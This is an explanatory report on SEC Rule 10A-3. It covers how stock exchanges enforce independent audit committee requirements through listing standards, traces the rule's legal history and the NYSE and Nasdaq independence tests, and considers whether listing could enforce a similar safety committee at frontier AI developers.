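# SEC Rule 10A-3: how stock exchanges enforce audit committee requirements, and what could play that role for AI developers

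## Stock exchanges, listing and audit committees

SEC Rule 10A-3 is a United States securities regulation that requires companies listed on a stock exchange to have an independent audit committee. An audit committee is the group of directors that oversees a company's financial reporting and the outside accountants who check it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, adopted the rule in 2003 because Congress had ordered it to in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after a run of accounting scandals. Congress had the SEC order the exchanges, which are private businesses, to refuse or remove the securities of companies without a proper committee, rather than creating a new penalty for those companies.

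A legislature that wanted a similar committee at the companies building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, would face the same problem Congress faced in 2002. Someone has to check that the committee exists and is independent of management, and must be able to take away something the company wants if it doesn't comply. If the company's shares are publicly traded, a stock exchange can take away its listing.

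### What an exchange sells

A company can sell shares without an exchange by raising money privately, and its shareholders can sell to anyone who will buy. A company that lists pays an exchange to admit its securities to trading on the exchange's market. In 1990 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) charged $36,800 at the start and then between $14,740 and $500,000 a year. *The Stock Exchange as a Firm* (Macey and Kanda, 1990) asks what companies got for this money, given that no law made them list, and divides a listing into four services: liquidity, monitoring of trading, a set of standard rules, and a signal to investors that the stock is of high quality.

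Liquidity is the best known of these. Investors want to be able to sell a share promptly, at a price close to the market's best estimate of what the company's future earnings are worth. If they doubt that they can, they pay less for the share, and the founders selling it receive less. If buyers would pay $20 for a listed share and $19 for the same share unlisted, a company selling ten million shares would gain $10 million by listing, which is much more than the fees.

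The other services reduce the same discount. Investors fear that insiders will trade on secret information or that professionals will manipulate the price, and they have little reason to believe a company's promise that this will not happen. An exchange gathers the trading in one place, where abuses are easier to spot. Its standard rules save each company from writing its own. The SEC's 2004 *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* also lists visibility and prestige as benefits of listing, and notes that an active market in a company's existing shares makes it easier for the company to raise more capital later.

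Macey and Kanda argued that this gives an exchange less power over a company than it might seem. In their view, a stock's liquidity depends mostly on the company itself, specifically on how many shares it has outstanding and how often it produces news worth trading on. They also argued that exchanges had close substitutes. A company that disliked the NYSE's terms could go elsewhere, above all to Nasdaq, which in 1990 was a computer network linking dealers and not legally an exchange.

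That argument is weaker for audit committees than for most exchange rules. Congress applied the requirement to Nasdaq as well as to the exchanges, so a company could not escape it by moving from one to the other. Nasdaq later became an exchange itself, in 2007, according to its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). A company can still turn to markets outside the exchanges or stay private, but it then gives up much of the benefit of being listed.

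The terms of the bargain are in the listing agreement, a contract between the company and the exchange. The NYSE's *Listing Agreement for Domestic Company* is two pages long. An officer signs it under a resolution of the company's governing body and commits the company to all "current and future" rules of the exchange. The word "future" carries a lot of weight, because it lets the exchange add a requirement years later and hold every company already on its market to it. The company also promises to:

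- tell the exchange promptly, in writing, of anything that will put it out of compliance with the listing requirements;
- hand over information that the exchange reasonably requests;
- file its financial reports with the SEC on time, and pay its fees.

Under the last clause, the exchange may suspend trading in the company's securities and begin delisting them (removing them from its market), with or without prior notice, subject to the law and SEC rules. It may do so if the company breaks any part of the agreement, or if the exchange decides "in its sole discretion" that delisting is in the public interest or otherwise warranted.

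### A business that is also a regulator

Stock exchanges compete for listings. At the end of 2025, Nasdaq had 4,480 companies on its main US market, and it names the NYSE as its main competitor for larger companies. Twenty operating companies moved to Nasdaq that year from the NYSE or its smaller sister exchange, NYSE American. The NYSE belongs to Intercontinental Exchange, which also runs futures markets. Intercontinental Exchange's 2025 results, *20th consecutive year of record revenues*, show $495 million of revenue from listings, about 9 percent of the net revenue of its exchange business. Both parent companies answer to shareholders, and each lists its shares on its own exchange.

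These same businesses write and enforce rules backed by federal law. Exchanges made rules for brokers and companies long before the federal government regulated them. New York brokers signed their first agreement in 1792, and the NYSE adopted a constitution in 1817. After the crash of 1929, Senate hearings exposed the NYSE's failures to investigate market manipulation. Congress responded with the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which required exchanges to register with the SEC and to act as self-regulatory organizations, private bodies that write and enforce rules under the SEC's supervision.

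Congress left much of the industry's regulation to private bodies because, as the SEC recounted in 2004, direct federal regulation seemed too expensive and inefficient, and trading practices were so complicated that the rules had to be written by people close to the trading. Exchanges could also set higher standards of conduct than the government did. The arrangement had a clear drawback from the beginning, because an exchange earns fees from the companies it polices.

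To register under Section 6 of the Act, an exchange must satisfy the SEC that it can enforce the securities laws and its own rules against "its members and persons associated with its members". Members are the brokers and dealers who trade on the exchange. A company whose shares trade there is not a member, so the exchange's power over it comes largely from the listing agreement and the ability to delist it.

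The rules in that agreement are subject to SEC oversight, however. An exchange must submit changes in its rules to the SEC, which typically publishes them for comment before approving or rejecting them. These rules include the listing standards, which are the conditions an exchange sets for admitting a company's securities and keeping them on its market. At Nasdaq, a listing qualifications department checks each applicant against the standards and then monitors the company for as long as it stays listed. Some standards are financial, and others, including the audit committee requirement, concern how the company governs itself.

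### What an audit committee does

A company's managers prepare its financial statements. An outside accounting firm, the auditor, examines them and gives an opinion on whether they present the company's finances fairly. Investors who have never seen the company's books rely on that opinion. But the company pays the auditor, and if the managers choose the auditor, negotiate its fee and can replace it, an auditor that challenges their figures risks losing the client.

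An audit committee puts directors, rather than managers, in charge of the company's relationship with its auditor. The law defines it as a committee that the board of directors sets up from among its own members to oversee the company's accounting, financial reporting and the audits of its financial statements. If a board has no such committee, the whole board counts as the audit committee, and every director must meet the independence test. A committee with full authority hires the auditor, sets its pay and can question it about the accounts. The auditor can also take disagreements with management to the committee.

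An audit committee works only if its members don't depend on the company's managers. An independent director has none of the ties to the company that a given rule forbids, such as a job there or a consulting fee, though rules differ on which ties they forbid. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), the release that adopted Rule 10A-3, explains the concern in terms of incentives. Managers face pressure to meet the market's short-term expectations, and pay tied to the share price adds to it, so they have a reason to prefer flattering accounts. Directors who don't depend on the managers are better placed to judge whether the accounts are accurate.

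There was some evidence for this well before 2003. In the mid-1970s the SEC investigated companies that had made questionable or illegal payments at home and abroad, and found that nearly all had used misleading records to hide the payments from auditors and directors. Hills (1976), a letter from the SEC's chairman, Roderick Hills, to the new head of the NYSE, covers the cases that led to enforcement action. Some of the companies had no audit committee. In all but one of the rest, the committee had existed for only part of the relevant period or was not wholly independent of management.

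The pattern is suggestive, but Hills looked only at companies that had gone wrong. He estimated that perhaps two-thirds of NYSE companies already had independent committees, and his letter does not compare the two groups for size, industry or anything else that might explain the difference. When the SEC approved an audit committee rule for the NYSE the next year, it said that such committees would not eliminate all abuse.

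### Audit committees before 2002

Loomis (1978), in a speech from inside the SEC, said that banks and insurance companies had audit committees early, apparently because statutes required their directors to conduct audits themselves, and that General Motors had one from 1939. The wider push began after McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, was exposed in 1938 for reporting large stocks of goods that did not exist. In 1940 the SEC urged companies to form committees of directors who were not officers. It repeated the advice in 1972, and in 1974 it made companies disclose whether they had a committee. In May 1976, Hills suggested that the NYSE put the requirement into its listing policies to achieve the aim "without increasing direct government regulation". He conceded that the burden might make the exchange less attractive to companies. By August the NYSE had drafted a rule requiring at least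 three independent directors, none of them an officer or employee, as a condition of listing and of staying listed. The SEC's *Commission Approves NYSE Rule to Require Independent Audit Committees* (1977) announced that every domestic company with common stock on the NYSE had to have a committee by June 30, 1978. Listing was thus used to enforce a rule about boards a generation before Sarbanes-Oxley, although in 1977 the exchange was acting on a suggestion.

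Two decades later the NYSE and the National Association of Securities Dealers, which then ran Nasdaq, sponsored a Blue Ribbon Committee to study how well audit committees worked. It made ten recommendations in 1999, and the exchanges tightened their standards that December. Companies now needed a written charter for the committee and at least three members who could read financial statements, one of them with a background in accounting or finance. Boards still had a good deal of discretion. Under the NYSE's standards, described in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (1999), a director whose firm did business with the company could serve if the board judged that the relationship would not affect the director's independence. Nasdaq let a board appoint one member who failed its independence test if the board disclosed its reasons, and FindLaw's *Memorandum* (2000) notes that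 small business filers were exempt from the new membership requirements. Some companies told the NYSE that the changes would do little to prevent fraud. Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after its accounts proved to be false, and in June 2002 the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted that it had booked billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. Both companies already had audit committees, so Congress mainly needed to make such committees more independent and give them real authority over the auditor. Nowak and Liang (2003), two practicing lawyers, called the change in the committee's role "evolutionary, not revolutionary" a few months after the Act passed.

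### From Congress to the committee

The system that came out of the 2002 Act passes a single requirement through five sets of hands:

1. Congress, in what became section 10A(m) of the Securities Exchange Act, told the SEC to make a rule for the exchanges.
2. The SEC adopted Rule 10A-3, which forbids an exchange to list the securities of a company that does not meet the audit committee requirements.
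3. Each exchange wrote those requirements into its listing standards, added some of its own, and applies them to the companies on its market.
4. The company, having promised in its listing agreement to follow the exchange's rules, puts independent directors on the committee and funds its work.
5. The committee hires, pays and oversees the auditor.

A company with no listed securities has no duty under Rule 10A-3, even if its size requires it to file public financial reports with the SEC.

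## How Congress reached companies through the SEC and the exchanges

The U.S. Congress put the audit committee requirement in section 301 of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*. The section, which is about two pages long, added subsection 10A(m) to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The subsection gave the SEC 270 days to make a rule directing the exchanges "to prohibit the listing of any security of an issuer" that failed to meet the subsection's requirements. These cover the audit committee's independence, its authority over the auditor, complaints about accounting, outside advisers and funding. The SEC also had to direct "national securities associations" to do the same, which is how the requirement reached Nasdaq.

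The words "any security" cover companies that list only bonds, as well as those that list shares on one exchange and bonds on another. A few commenters asked the SEC to leave debt out of the rule. The SEC declined because Congress had treated debt and shares differently elsewhere in the Act but not in this provision. A company therefore can't escape the requirement by delisting its shares and keeping its bonds listed. But under Rule 10A-3, a company that is subject to the requirements through one listed security doesn't have to comply again for its others. A subsidiary that lists only bonds can rely on its listed parent's committee if the parent owns at least half of it or includes it in consolidated accounts.

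Congress also required the SEC's rule to give a company a chance to correct a defect before an exchange bars its securities. A committee can fall short of the requirements because a member dies or resigns, and immediate delisting would punish the shareholders for it.

The SEC's power to make exceptions under the subsection is narrow. It may exempt "a particular relationship" from Congress's two independence tests, which bar committee members from taking consulting or similar fees from the company and from being affiliated with it. For example, the SEC exempted directors who sit on the boards of both a listed company and its affiliate, if they are otherwise independent of both. The subsection gives the SEC no similar power to excuse a company from funding its committee or to let managers keep control of the auditor.

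Congress wrote several of the requirements as direct commands to companies, such as "Each issuer shall provide for appropriate funding". Read alone, these commands might seem to bind companies that file reports with the SEC but have no listed securities, since the Act counts them as issuers too. The SEC read the commands together with the listing ban, so they do not bind those companies.

### Why the SEC needed an order from Congress

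Section 301 does not explain why Congress went through the exchanges, but the law at the time suggests a reason. Corporate governance, meaning the division of power among a company's managers, directors and shareholders, was mostly a matter of state law. In 1988 the SEC tried to regulate part of it through exchange rules, but it lost in court.

The SEC has two main powers over an exchange's rules, and Congress put both into roughly their present form in 1975. Under Section 19(b) of the Exchange Act, the SEC reviews the rule changes that exchanges submit for approval. After the comment period, it must approve a change that it finds consistent with the Act and disapprove one that it doesn't. It can't reject a listing standard merely because it would prefer a different one.

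Section 19(c) lets the SEC rewrite an exchange's rules on its own initiative, but only to ensure that the exchange is fairly run, to bring its rules into line with the Act, or otherwise to further the Act's purposes. The last purpose is vague, and the 1988 dispute was about how much it allowed the SEC to do.

The dispute began in 1984, when General Motors announced that it would issue a second class of stock with half a vote per share. The NYSE had long required listed companies to give each common share one vote. *The Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (Williams, 1990) recounts that the NYSE balked at enforcing its rule and two years later asked the SEC for permission to relax it. The SEC instead used section 19(c) to adopt Rule 19c-4, which barred exchanges from listing the stock of a company that took away or reduced existing shareholders' votes per share, even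 if the shareholders had approved the change. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large companies, challenged the rule.

A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule in an opinion by Judge Stephen Williams. The SEC's best argument rested on section 14 of the Act, which lets it regulate how managers ask shareholders for their votes and which, it said, was meant to ensure fair voting by shareholders. Williams answered that almost any rule can further a purpose if the purpose is stated broadly enough, so a court has to look at the means Congress chose. In section 14, Congress had mainly chosen disclosure. It wanted shareholders to have good information when they voted, and it did not try to regulate what they voted for.

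The SEC also argued that exchanges might compete for listings by lowering their standards. The NYSE's conduct toward General Motors gave the SEC some reason to worry. Williams did not deny that this could happen, but he thought the same argument would apply to every part of corporate law. Accepting it would let the SEC "establish a federal corporate law by using access to national capital markets" to enforce it. Among the other matters he said the SEC would then control were independent directors and independent audit committees. When the judges asked the SEC's lawyer which state corporate rules the agency could not regulate, the lawyer conceded only that further intrusions "would present more difficult situations".

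Williams left open whether the SEC could have relied on other parts of the Act, but the decision made it risky for the SEC to impose an audit committee rule on an unwilling exchange. The SEC could still approve a rule that an exchange proposed, and it could hint that it would welcome one, as Roderick Hills had done in his 1976 letter to the NYSE. A footnote in the opinion repeats one scholar's term for this practice, "regulation by raised eyebrow". But hints work only if the exchange cooperates, and the NYSE had shown with General Motors that it might not hold to a rule that a large company disliked.

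Williams had written that if the SEC thought shareholder voting needed more than disclosure, it would have to go to Congress. In 2002 Congress added a requirement for independent audit committees to the Exchange Act, the kind of requirement the court had said the SEC could not impose on its own authority. The SEC no longer had to derive such a requirement from the Act's general purposes. If an exchange's rules fell short, the SEC could use its power under section 19(c) to bring them into line with the Act.

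### What happened to a rule without a mandate

A more recent case suggests that exchange rules, too, must be connected to something Congress has authorized. In 2020 Nasdaq proposed requiring its listed companies to publish figures on the gender, race and LGBTQ+ identity of their directors. Most companies would also have to include at least two directors from groups that Nasdaq defined as diverse, or explain why they did not. The SEC approved the rules in 2021 under section 19(b), reasoning that many investors wanted the information. Two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment and the National Center for Public Policy Research, challenged the approval.

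In December 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, voted nine to eight to throw out the approval. Writing for the majority in *Alliance for Fair Board Recruitment v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Oldham (2024) held that an exchange's rule must relate to the purposes of the Exchange Act. Those purposes are chiefly to protect investors from fraud, manipulation and speculation, and to remove barriers to competition in securities trading. On this view, disclosure is a means to those ends rather than a purpose in itself, so investor demand for information was not enough to justify the rule. Oldham also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

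Oldham used audit committees as an example of a legitimate governance requirement. Congress had required independent audit committees after Enron and WorldCom because it thought they would help prevent fraud. Oldham wrote that an exchange could reasonably conclude that a majority-independent board would also help prevent fraud, even though Congress had not required one.

Stephen Higginson, writing for the eight dissenters, thought the majority had misunderstood what an exchange is. Nasdaq is a private company that competes with other exchanges for contracts with companies, and Congress gave the SEC only limited power to interfere with those contracts. He also thought the burden was light, since a company could comply by stating that it did not consider the information useful to investors.

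The dissent has some support in *Business Roundtable*. Williams had read the "related to the purposes" test as a limit on the governmental power that an exchange holds over its members, the brokers who trade there. He reasoned that an exchange does not use that power when it delists a company, so it could adopt some listing rules unrelated to the Act's purposes. The Fifth Circuit majority applied the test to listing rules too. The two courts therefore differ on how much an exchange can require on its own initiative. The disagreement went no further in this case, and Nasdaq told its companies the day after the decision that it would not seek further review, according to BCLP's *Nasdaq concedes invalidation of board diversity rule by divided fifth circuit en banc* (2024), a law firm's bulletin.

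Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, an exchange that chose on its own to require AI developers to have a safety committee would have to tie that committee to fraud or another of the Act's concerns. It might be able to do this for risks that could mislead investors about the company's finances, but it would have more trouble if the committee's job was to protect the public from the company's models. An express order from Congress would remove this difficulty.

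### The timetable

Rule 10A-3 took effect on April 25, 2003, one day before the SEC's 270-day deadline. The exchanges then had to write their own rules and get them approved before companies had to do anything.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 30, 2002 | Sarbanes-Oxley becomes law |
| January 2003 | SEC proposes Rule 10A-3 |
| April 25, 2003 | Final rule takes effect |
| July 15, 2003 | Deadline for exchanges to send draft rules to the SEC |
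| December 1, 2003 | Deadline for the SEC's approval of those rules |
| First annual meeting after January 15, 2004, or October 31, 2004 if earlier | Most companies must comply |
| July 31, 2005 | Foreign private issuers and small businesses must comply |

The SEC first proposed applying the new standards to all companies within a year of the final rule's publication. Many commenters objected that this deadline would fall in the middle of the 2004 annual meeting season. Shareholders normally elect directors at annual meetings, so some companies would have had to call a special meeting just to fill a committee seat. The SEC tied the deadline to the annual meeting instead.

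The SEC gave foreign private issuers (non-US companies that meet an SEC test) more time to comply because some came from countries with few qualified audit committee candidates and had never faced such a rule. It gave the same extension to small businesses, defined as US or Canadian companies with less than $25 million in revenue and less than $25 million of publicly held shares.

### Dividing the work between the SEC and the exchanges

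The SEC received more than 185 comments on its proposal, and commenters repeatedly disagreed about how much of the independence standard the SEC should write itself. Some investor advocates wanted it to list every tie that would disqualify a director. A larger group wanted to leave that to the exchanges, with the SEC reviewing their rules. The SEC agreed with the larger group. It kept to the two tests that Congress had written and relied on the exchanges to cover other business dealings, more distant relatives and recent ties that had already ended. Under the SEC's tests alone, a company's former finance chief could join the audit committee immediately after leaving the job.

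The SEC was much stricter about exceptions. Nasdaq and at least one other market let a board appoint an audit committee member who failed the independence test, and the exchanges generally wanted to keep this freedom. Investor groups feared that boards were already using such exceptions more widely than intended, or would start to. The SEC refused to allow the exception for its two tests. It also refused to consider waivers for individual directors or let the exchanges grant them, saying that ruling out waivers would keep the requirements consistent and easier to administer.

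Companies and their advisers asked the SEC to allow small payments to committee members, as several exchanges already did. The SEC rejected this too, because Congress had banned "any" consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee. It reasoned that if the payment was trivial, the company could easily buy the service from someone else.

Almost everyone who commented on reporting violations agreed that a company should have to notify its exchange promptly once an executive officer learned of a serious one. Commenters disagreed on whether companies should also have to regularly confirm that they were complying. Two exchanges said they already required such confirmations or planned to. The SEC required the notices but let the exchanges decide whether to require confirmations and how long companies would have to correct violations.

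The exchanges could therefore make the requirements tougher but could not excuse a company from the federal minimum. This division is sensible because exchanges compete for listings, so they are more likely to be tempted to grant exceptions than to add requirements. But competition also tempts them to monitor companies loosely and delay acting, and the SEC left them considerable freedom over both.

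### Congress uses the method again

Congress used the exchanges again in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis. The act added section 10C, on compensation committees (the directors who set executives' pay), to the Exchange Act. Congress again told the SEC to direct the exchanges to refuse to list the securities of companies that did not comply, and required that companies get a chance to correct defects.

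Congress gave the exchanges more discretion over compensation committees, however, than it had over audit committees in 2002. It had banned audit committee members from accepting consulting fees from the company or being affiliated with it. Now it told the exchanges to consider those ties when writing their own definitions of independence for compensation committees, and it let them exempt categories of companies. The SEC adopted Rule 10C-1 in June 2012, about eleven months after its deadline.

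Another section of Dodd-Frank, now section 10D of the Exchange Act, concerns pay that executives received on the basis of wrong accounts. It is especially useful for judging the indirect route because Congress had already tried a direct one. Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley required a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to repay bonuses they received, and profits they made from selling its stock, in the twelve months after the company first issued faulty accounts. The requirement applied if the company had to correct those accounts because of misconduct.

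In 2010 Congress kept section 304 and added a broader requirement as a condition of listing. Under Rule 10D-1, a listed company must have a policy for recovering excess incentive pay from its current and former executive officers. The policy must cover the three years before the company had to correct its accounts and apply whether or not anyone committed misconduct. A company that does not adopt and follow the policy faces delisting.

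Congress set no deadline for this rule. The SEC adopted it in October 2022, and companies had until December 2023 to put their policies in place, more than thirteen years after the law passed. The exchanges caused only a small part of that delay. The audit committee rule had moved through the same channels much faster because the SEC had a statutory deadline.

### A listing condition or a direct duty

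Congress could have imposed the audit committee requirement directly, as it did with other duties in Sarbanes-Oxley. One section bans directors and officers from misleading an auditor, and only the SEC can enforce that ban in civil cases. Another bars them from trading in their company's stock while employees' retirement accounts are frozen. If they trade anyway, the company can sue for the profits, and a shareholder can sue on its behalf if it fails to act. Both sections place a duty on particular people and let someone enforce it in court, whereas Rule 10A-3 is enforced mainly through the company's listing on the exchange.

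A direct duty can also take effect sooner. Congress gave the SEC only 30 days to put in force a rule requiring chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports. Most listed companies had up to 27 months from the Act's passage to bring their audit committees into line, partly because recruiting a director can take months, much longer than signing a certificate. About seven of the 27 months went to writing and approving the exchanges' rules, which is a better measure of the delay from the indirect route.

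Working through the exchanges also limits which companies the law can reach. In 2003 companies could have their shares quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board or the Pink Sheets, services that published dealers' prices for shares traded outside the exchanges. These services had no listing agreements with the companies and set no standards for them, so the SEC left the services out of Rule 10A-3. A company could therefore have public shareholders and actively traded shares without an independent audit committee. If Congress had placed the duty directly on companies, it could have covered every company that files reports with the SEC, or private companies as well.

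Working through the exchanges gave Congress an existing system of supervision. The SEC estimated in 2003 that about 7,250 companies had securities on the exchanges or Nasdaq. If Congress had imposed the duty on companies directly, the SEC would have had to check their boards itself and bring a case against each company that refused to comply. The exchanges already had the staff and listing agreements for this work, and they could add stricter requirements without another act of Congress.

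The NYSE had required audit committees since 1978, so in 2002 Congress was strengthening a requirement that exchanges already knew how to apply. That made the indirect route a good choice. It would be less attractive for a new kind of committee that no gatekeeper had supervised, because someone would first have to build the expertise that the exchanges already had.

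## What the rule and the exchanges require of an audit committee

Paragraph (b) of Rule 10A-3 contains the five requirements that Congress imposed through the exchanges. Every member of the audit committee must be an independent director. The committee must also be directly responsible for the outside auditor, have procedures for handling complaints about accounting, be able to hire its own advisers, and have the funding it needs. The eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, the government's online copy of the rule, shows that the SEC has amended the rule only twice since 2003, most recently in 2008.

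The rule determines who may sit on the committee and what powers it has. It has no requirements for the committee's size, how often it meets or how much its members know about accounting, though the exchanges' own standards cover some of these.

### The ban on fees

An audit committee member must sit on the company's board, so outside experts who are not directors can't serve. A member also may not accept any "consulting, advisory, or other compensatory fee" from the company or its subsidiaries. Pay for serving on the board and its committees doesn't count, and the rule sets no limit on it. A retired executive may keep a pension from the company if the amount is fixed and doesn't depend on further work.

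If the ban covered only the director, a company could get around it by paying the director's husband or law firm instead. The rule therefore also covers fees that go to:

- the director's spouse, minor child or stepchild, or an older child or stepchild who shares the director's home;
- a firm that provides the company with accounting, consulting, legal, investment banking or financial advisory services, if the director is a partner or executive officer there or holds a similar position.

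The family list is short. It leaves out a director's brother, and also his adult daughter if she has her own home, so either can work as a consultant to the company without affecting his place on the committee. But the rule makes no exception for ordinary jobs held by relatives on the list, so a director is disqualified if his wife earns a salary in the company's mail room.

The SEC included all partners because a partner's income can rise with the firm's fees even if someone else does the work. It declined to extend the ban to every employee, so a junior lawyer at the firm can still qualify. A limited partner who invested in the firm but plays no part in its services can also qualify. The ban also does not cover ordinary banking, such as lending, check clearing and holding securities for customers. An executive of a bank that has lent the company $500 million can pass the fee test, as long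 as the bank does not also advise the company.

### The ban on affiliates

The second test bars affiliates of the company or of a subsidiary. An affiliate is a person who controls the company, is controlled by it, or is under the same control as it. Control means the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or some other means. There is no formula for deciding whether someone has control, and it depends on all the facts.

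The SEC created a safe harbor to spare most directors that analysis. Under it, a person who owns no more than 10 percent of any class of the company's voting shares, and is not one of its executive officers, does not count as controlling the company. Some commenters worried that people would treat 10 percent as a ceiling, so the SEC added a paragraph to the rule stating that owning more than 10 percent creates no presumption of control. A director who owns 15 percent has to look at the facts, and may well not control the company if another shareholder owns 60 percent.

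The test also covers an affiliate's executive officers, general partners and managing members, and any of its directors who are also its employees. If a venture capital fund controls a company, the fund's general partner can't serve on the company's audit committee. The SEC first proposed to include every "designee" of an affiliate too. Commenters pointed out that a controlling shareholder can elect the whole board, so every director might count as a designee, including those with no other tie to the shareholder. The SEC dropped the word but warned that an affiliate could not evade the rule by appointing someone who acts on its instructions.

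For investment companies, such as listed funds, the second test is different. Their committee members cannot be "interested persons" under the Investment Company Act of 1940, a term meant to cover people with ties to a fund's investment adviser or to the firms that sell its shares.

### An example: the lawyer with 12 percent

Suppose a director owns 12 percent of the company's stock and is a partner in a law firm that advises the company. The firm has revenue of $40 million a year, and the company paid it $3 million of that last year.

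She fails the fee test because she is a partner in the firm and the firm provides legal services. She fails even though another partner handles the account, and she would fail even if the company had paid the firm only $3,000.

Her 12 percent stake is too large for the safe harbor, so someone has to examine whether she controls the company. She almost certainly does not if the founder has 55 percent of the votes, but she probably does if thousands of small investors hold the rest of the stock and a contract lets her choose half the board. In the first case, the law firm is her only problem under Rule 10A-3, and selling shares would not solve it.

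She could solve the problem by leaving the partnership, or the firm could stop working for the company. Either way she would immediately pass the SEC's fee test, which covers only current ties. The exchanges' tests also cover past ties. On Nasdaq, a partner is not independent if the company paid her firm more than 5 percent of the firm's revenue or $200,000, whichever is more, in the current fiscal year or any of the previous three. Five percent of $40 million is $2 million, so last year's $3 million would keep her off the committee for about three more years if she stayed at the firm. On the NYSE, the board would have to decide whether being a partner gave her a material relationship with the company. The stock matters less on the NYSE, which does not treat even a large shareholding as a bar by itself, because its concern is independence from management and a large shareholder often has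 good reason to want managers watched.

### Powers over the auditor, complaints, advisers and money

The committee must be directly responsible for appointing the outside auditor, setting its pay, deciding whether to keep it and overseeing its work. The SEC reads this to include the power to fire the auditor and the final say over all audit fees and terms. The auditor must report directly to the committee, which also resolves disagreements between the auditor and management about financial reporting.

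Suppose the auditor thinks a company has recorded $50 million of sales a year too early, and the chief financial officer disagrees. The auditor takes the dispute to the audit committee. The chief financial officer can argue their case but can't replace the auditor or cut its fee for raising the issue.

Shareholders keep any right they have to vote on the auditor. If the company recommends a firm to them, the committee must make the recommendation. In some countries a court or government body chooses or removes the auditor, and the committee then has whatever advisory role local law allows. The SEC also asked whether the committee should control the company's internal auditors, who check its controls and procedures. Most respondents said no, and the SEC left that requirement out of the rule.

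Third, the audit committee must set up procedures for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints from anyone about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. The procedures must also let employees, including those outside the finance department, raise concerns confidentially and anonymously. The committee needs these procedures because it gets much of its information from managers, who may not volunteer their own questionable practices, and employees who know about those practices may fear for their jobs.

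The SEC did not specify the procedures for handling complaints. Some commenters wanted it to, including consultants and other businesses that sold complaint-handling services. Many more wanted committees to have a choice, and the SEC agreed that a small company with few employees would need quite different procedures from a multinational with thousands.

The committee must also have authority to hire lawyers and other advisers when it decides it needs them. Lawyers hired by managers may have a conflict of interest if the committee is investigating those managers. Commenters supported this requirement as proposed.

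Finally, the company must fund the auditor, the committee's advisers and its ordinary administrative expenses, in amounts the committee considers appropriate. The committee needs this funding to use its other powers. Its right to hire a lawyer, for example, would be worth little if the chief financial officer could refuse to pay the bill. The SEC added administrative expenses after commenters noted that managers might otherwise control them. Almost all commenters who addressed a cap on funding opposed it, arguing that the members' legal duties to the company and oversight by the rest of the board would prevent extravagance.

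### What the exchanges add

The SEC approved the NYSE's current governance standards, section 303A of its Listed Company Manual, on November 4, 2003, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2004). Section 303A.06 requires listed companies to meet Rule 10A-3. The NYSE's own additional requirements are mainly in sections 303A.02, on director independence, and 303A.07, on audit committees. Nasdaq's equivalents are Rules 5605(a)(2) and 5605(c).

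| Subject | Rule 10A-3 | NYSE | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee size | No minimum | At least three | At least three |
| General test of independence | None beyond the bans on fees and affiliates | Board finds no material relationship with the company | Board finds no relationship that would interfere with independent judgment |
| Former employees | Eligible immediately | Barred for three years | Barred for three years |
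| Pay from the company, other than directors' fees | Any current fee is a bar | More than $120,000 in any 12 months of the last three years is a bar | Same as NYSE |
| Company's dealings with the director's firm | Any current fee for the listed professional services is a bar | Payments above $1 million or 2% of the firm's revenue, whichever is greater, in any of the last three years are a bar | Payments above $200,000 or 5% of the recipient's revenue, whichever is greater, in this year or the last three are a bar |
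| Past work on the company's audit for its outside auditor | No separate test | Barred for three years | Barred for three years |
| Financial knowledge | None required | All members financially literate, one with accounting or financial management expertise | All members able to read financial statements, one financially sophisticated |
| Written charter | Not required | Required | Required |
| Internal audit function | Not required | Required | Not required |

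A director has to pass both the federal tests and the exchange's tests, and each set can disqualify someone the other allows. Rule 10A-3 disqualifies a director who currently receives a $5,000 consulting fee, although that is far below the exchanges' $120,000 limit. The rule does not disqualify a former employee whose $500,000 salary ended last month, but both exchanges would keep that person off the committee for three years.

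The exchanges also count more relatives than the SEC. On the NYSE, a director's family includes parents, siblings, in-laws, and anyone else who shares the director's home, except domestic employees. A director whose brother was the company's chief financial officer two years ago therefore fails the NYSE's test, although the brother's job is irrelevant under Rule 10A-3.

The NYSE's April 2003 draft, printed in the Federal Register (2003), used a five-year look-back period, while the current standard uses three years. But the draft's limit on payments to directors was weaker. A director who had received more than $100,000 a year from the company was presumed not to be independent, and the board could set the presumption aside if no independent director objected. The current limit is $120,000, and a board can't set it aside.

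Nasdaq still lets a board appoint one director who fails Nasdaq's own test if, in unusual circumstances, the board decides that the company's interests require it. That person must pass both federal tests and can't be a current employee or an executive officer's relative. The appointment can last no more than two years, and the person may not chair the committee.

Both exchanges want audit committee members who can understand the accounts they oversee. The NYSE gives new members a reasonable time to become financially literate and lets the company's board decide what literacy means. Nasdaq requires members to be able to read a balance sheet, an income statement and a cash flow statement. It accepts experience as a chief executive or chief financial officer as evidence of financial sophistication.

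The NYSE requires the committee's charter, which sets out its purpose and duties, to include many duties that are not in Rule 10A-3. At least once a year, the committee must get a report from the outside auditor on the auditor's own quality controls, including any problems that official investigations have raised in the past five years. The committee must meet to discuss the annual and quarterly accounts with management and the auditor, and polling the members individually does not count as a meeting. It must also meet separately with management, the internal auditors and the outside auditor from time to time, and review its own performance every year.

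The charter must also cover risk, though the NYSE leaves assessing and managing it to the chief executive and other senior managers. The committee has to discuss the policies they use and the company's main financial risks. It doesn't have to approve individual decisions, and another body in the company can do most of the detailed work.

### The NYSE's proposal on internal audit

The NYSE also requires each listed company to have an internal audit function, which reports to management and the audit committee on the company's controls and handling of risk. The company can use its own staff or hire an outside firm, but not the firm that audits its accounts. Since August 2013, companies new to the stock market have had a year after listing to set up this function (Davis Polk, *NYSE IPO Companies Gain a Transition Period to Meet Internal Audit Requirements*, 2013).

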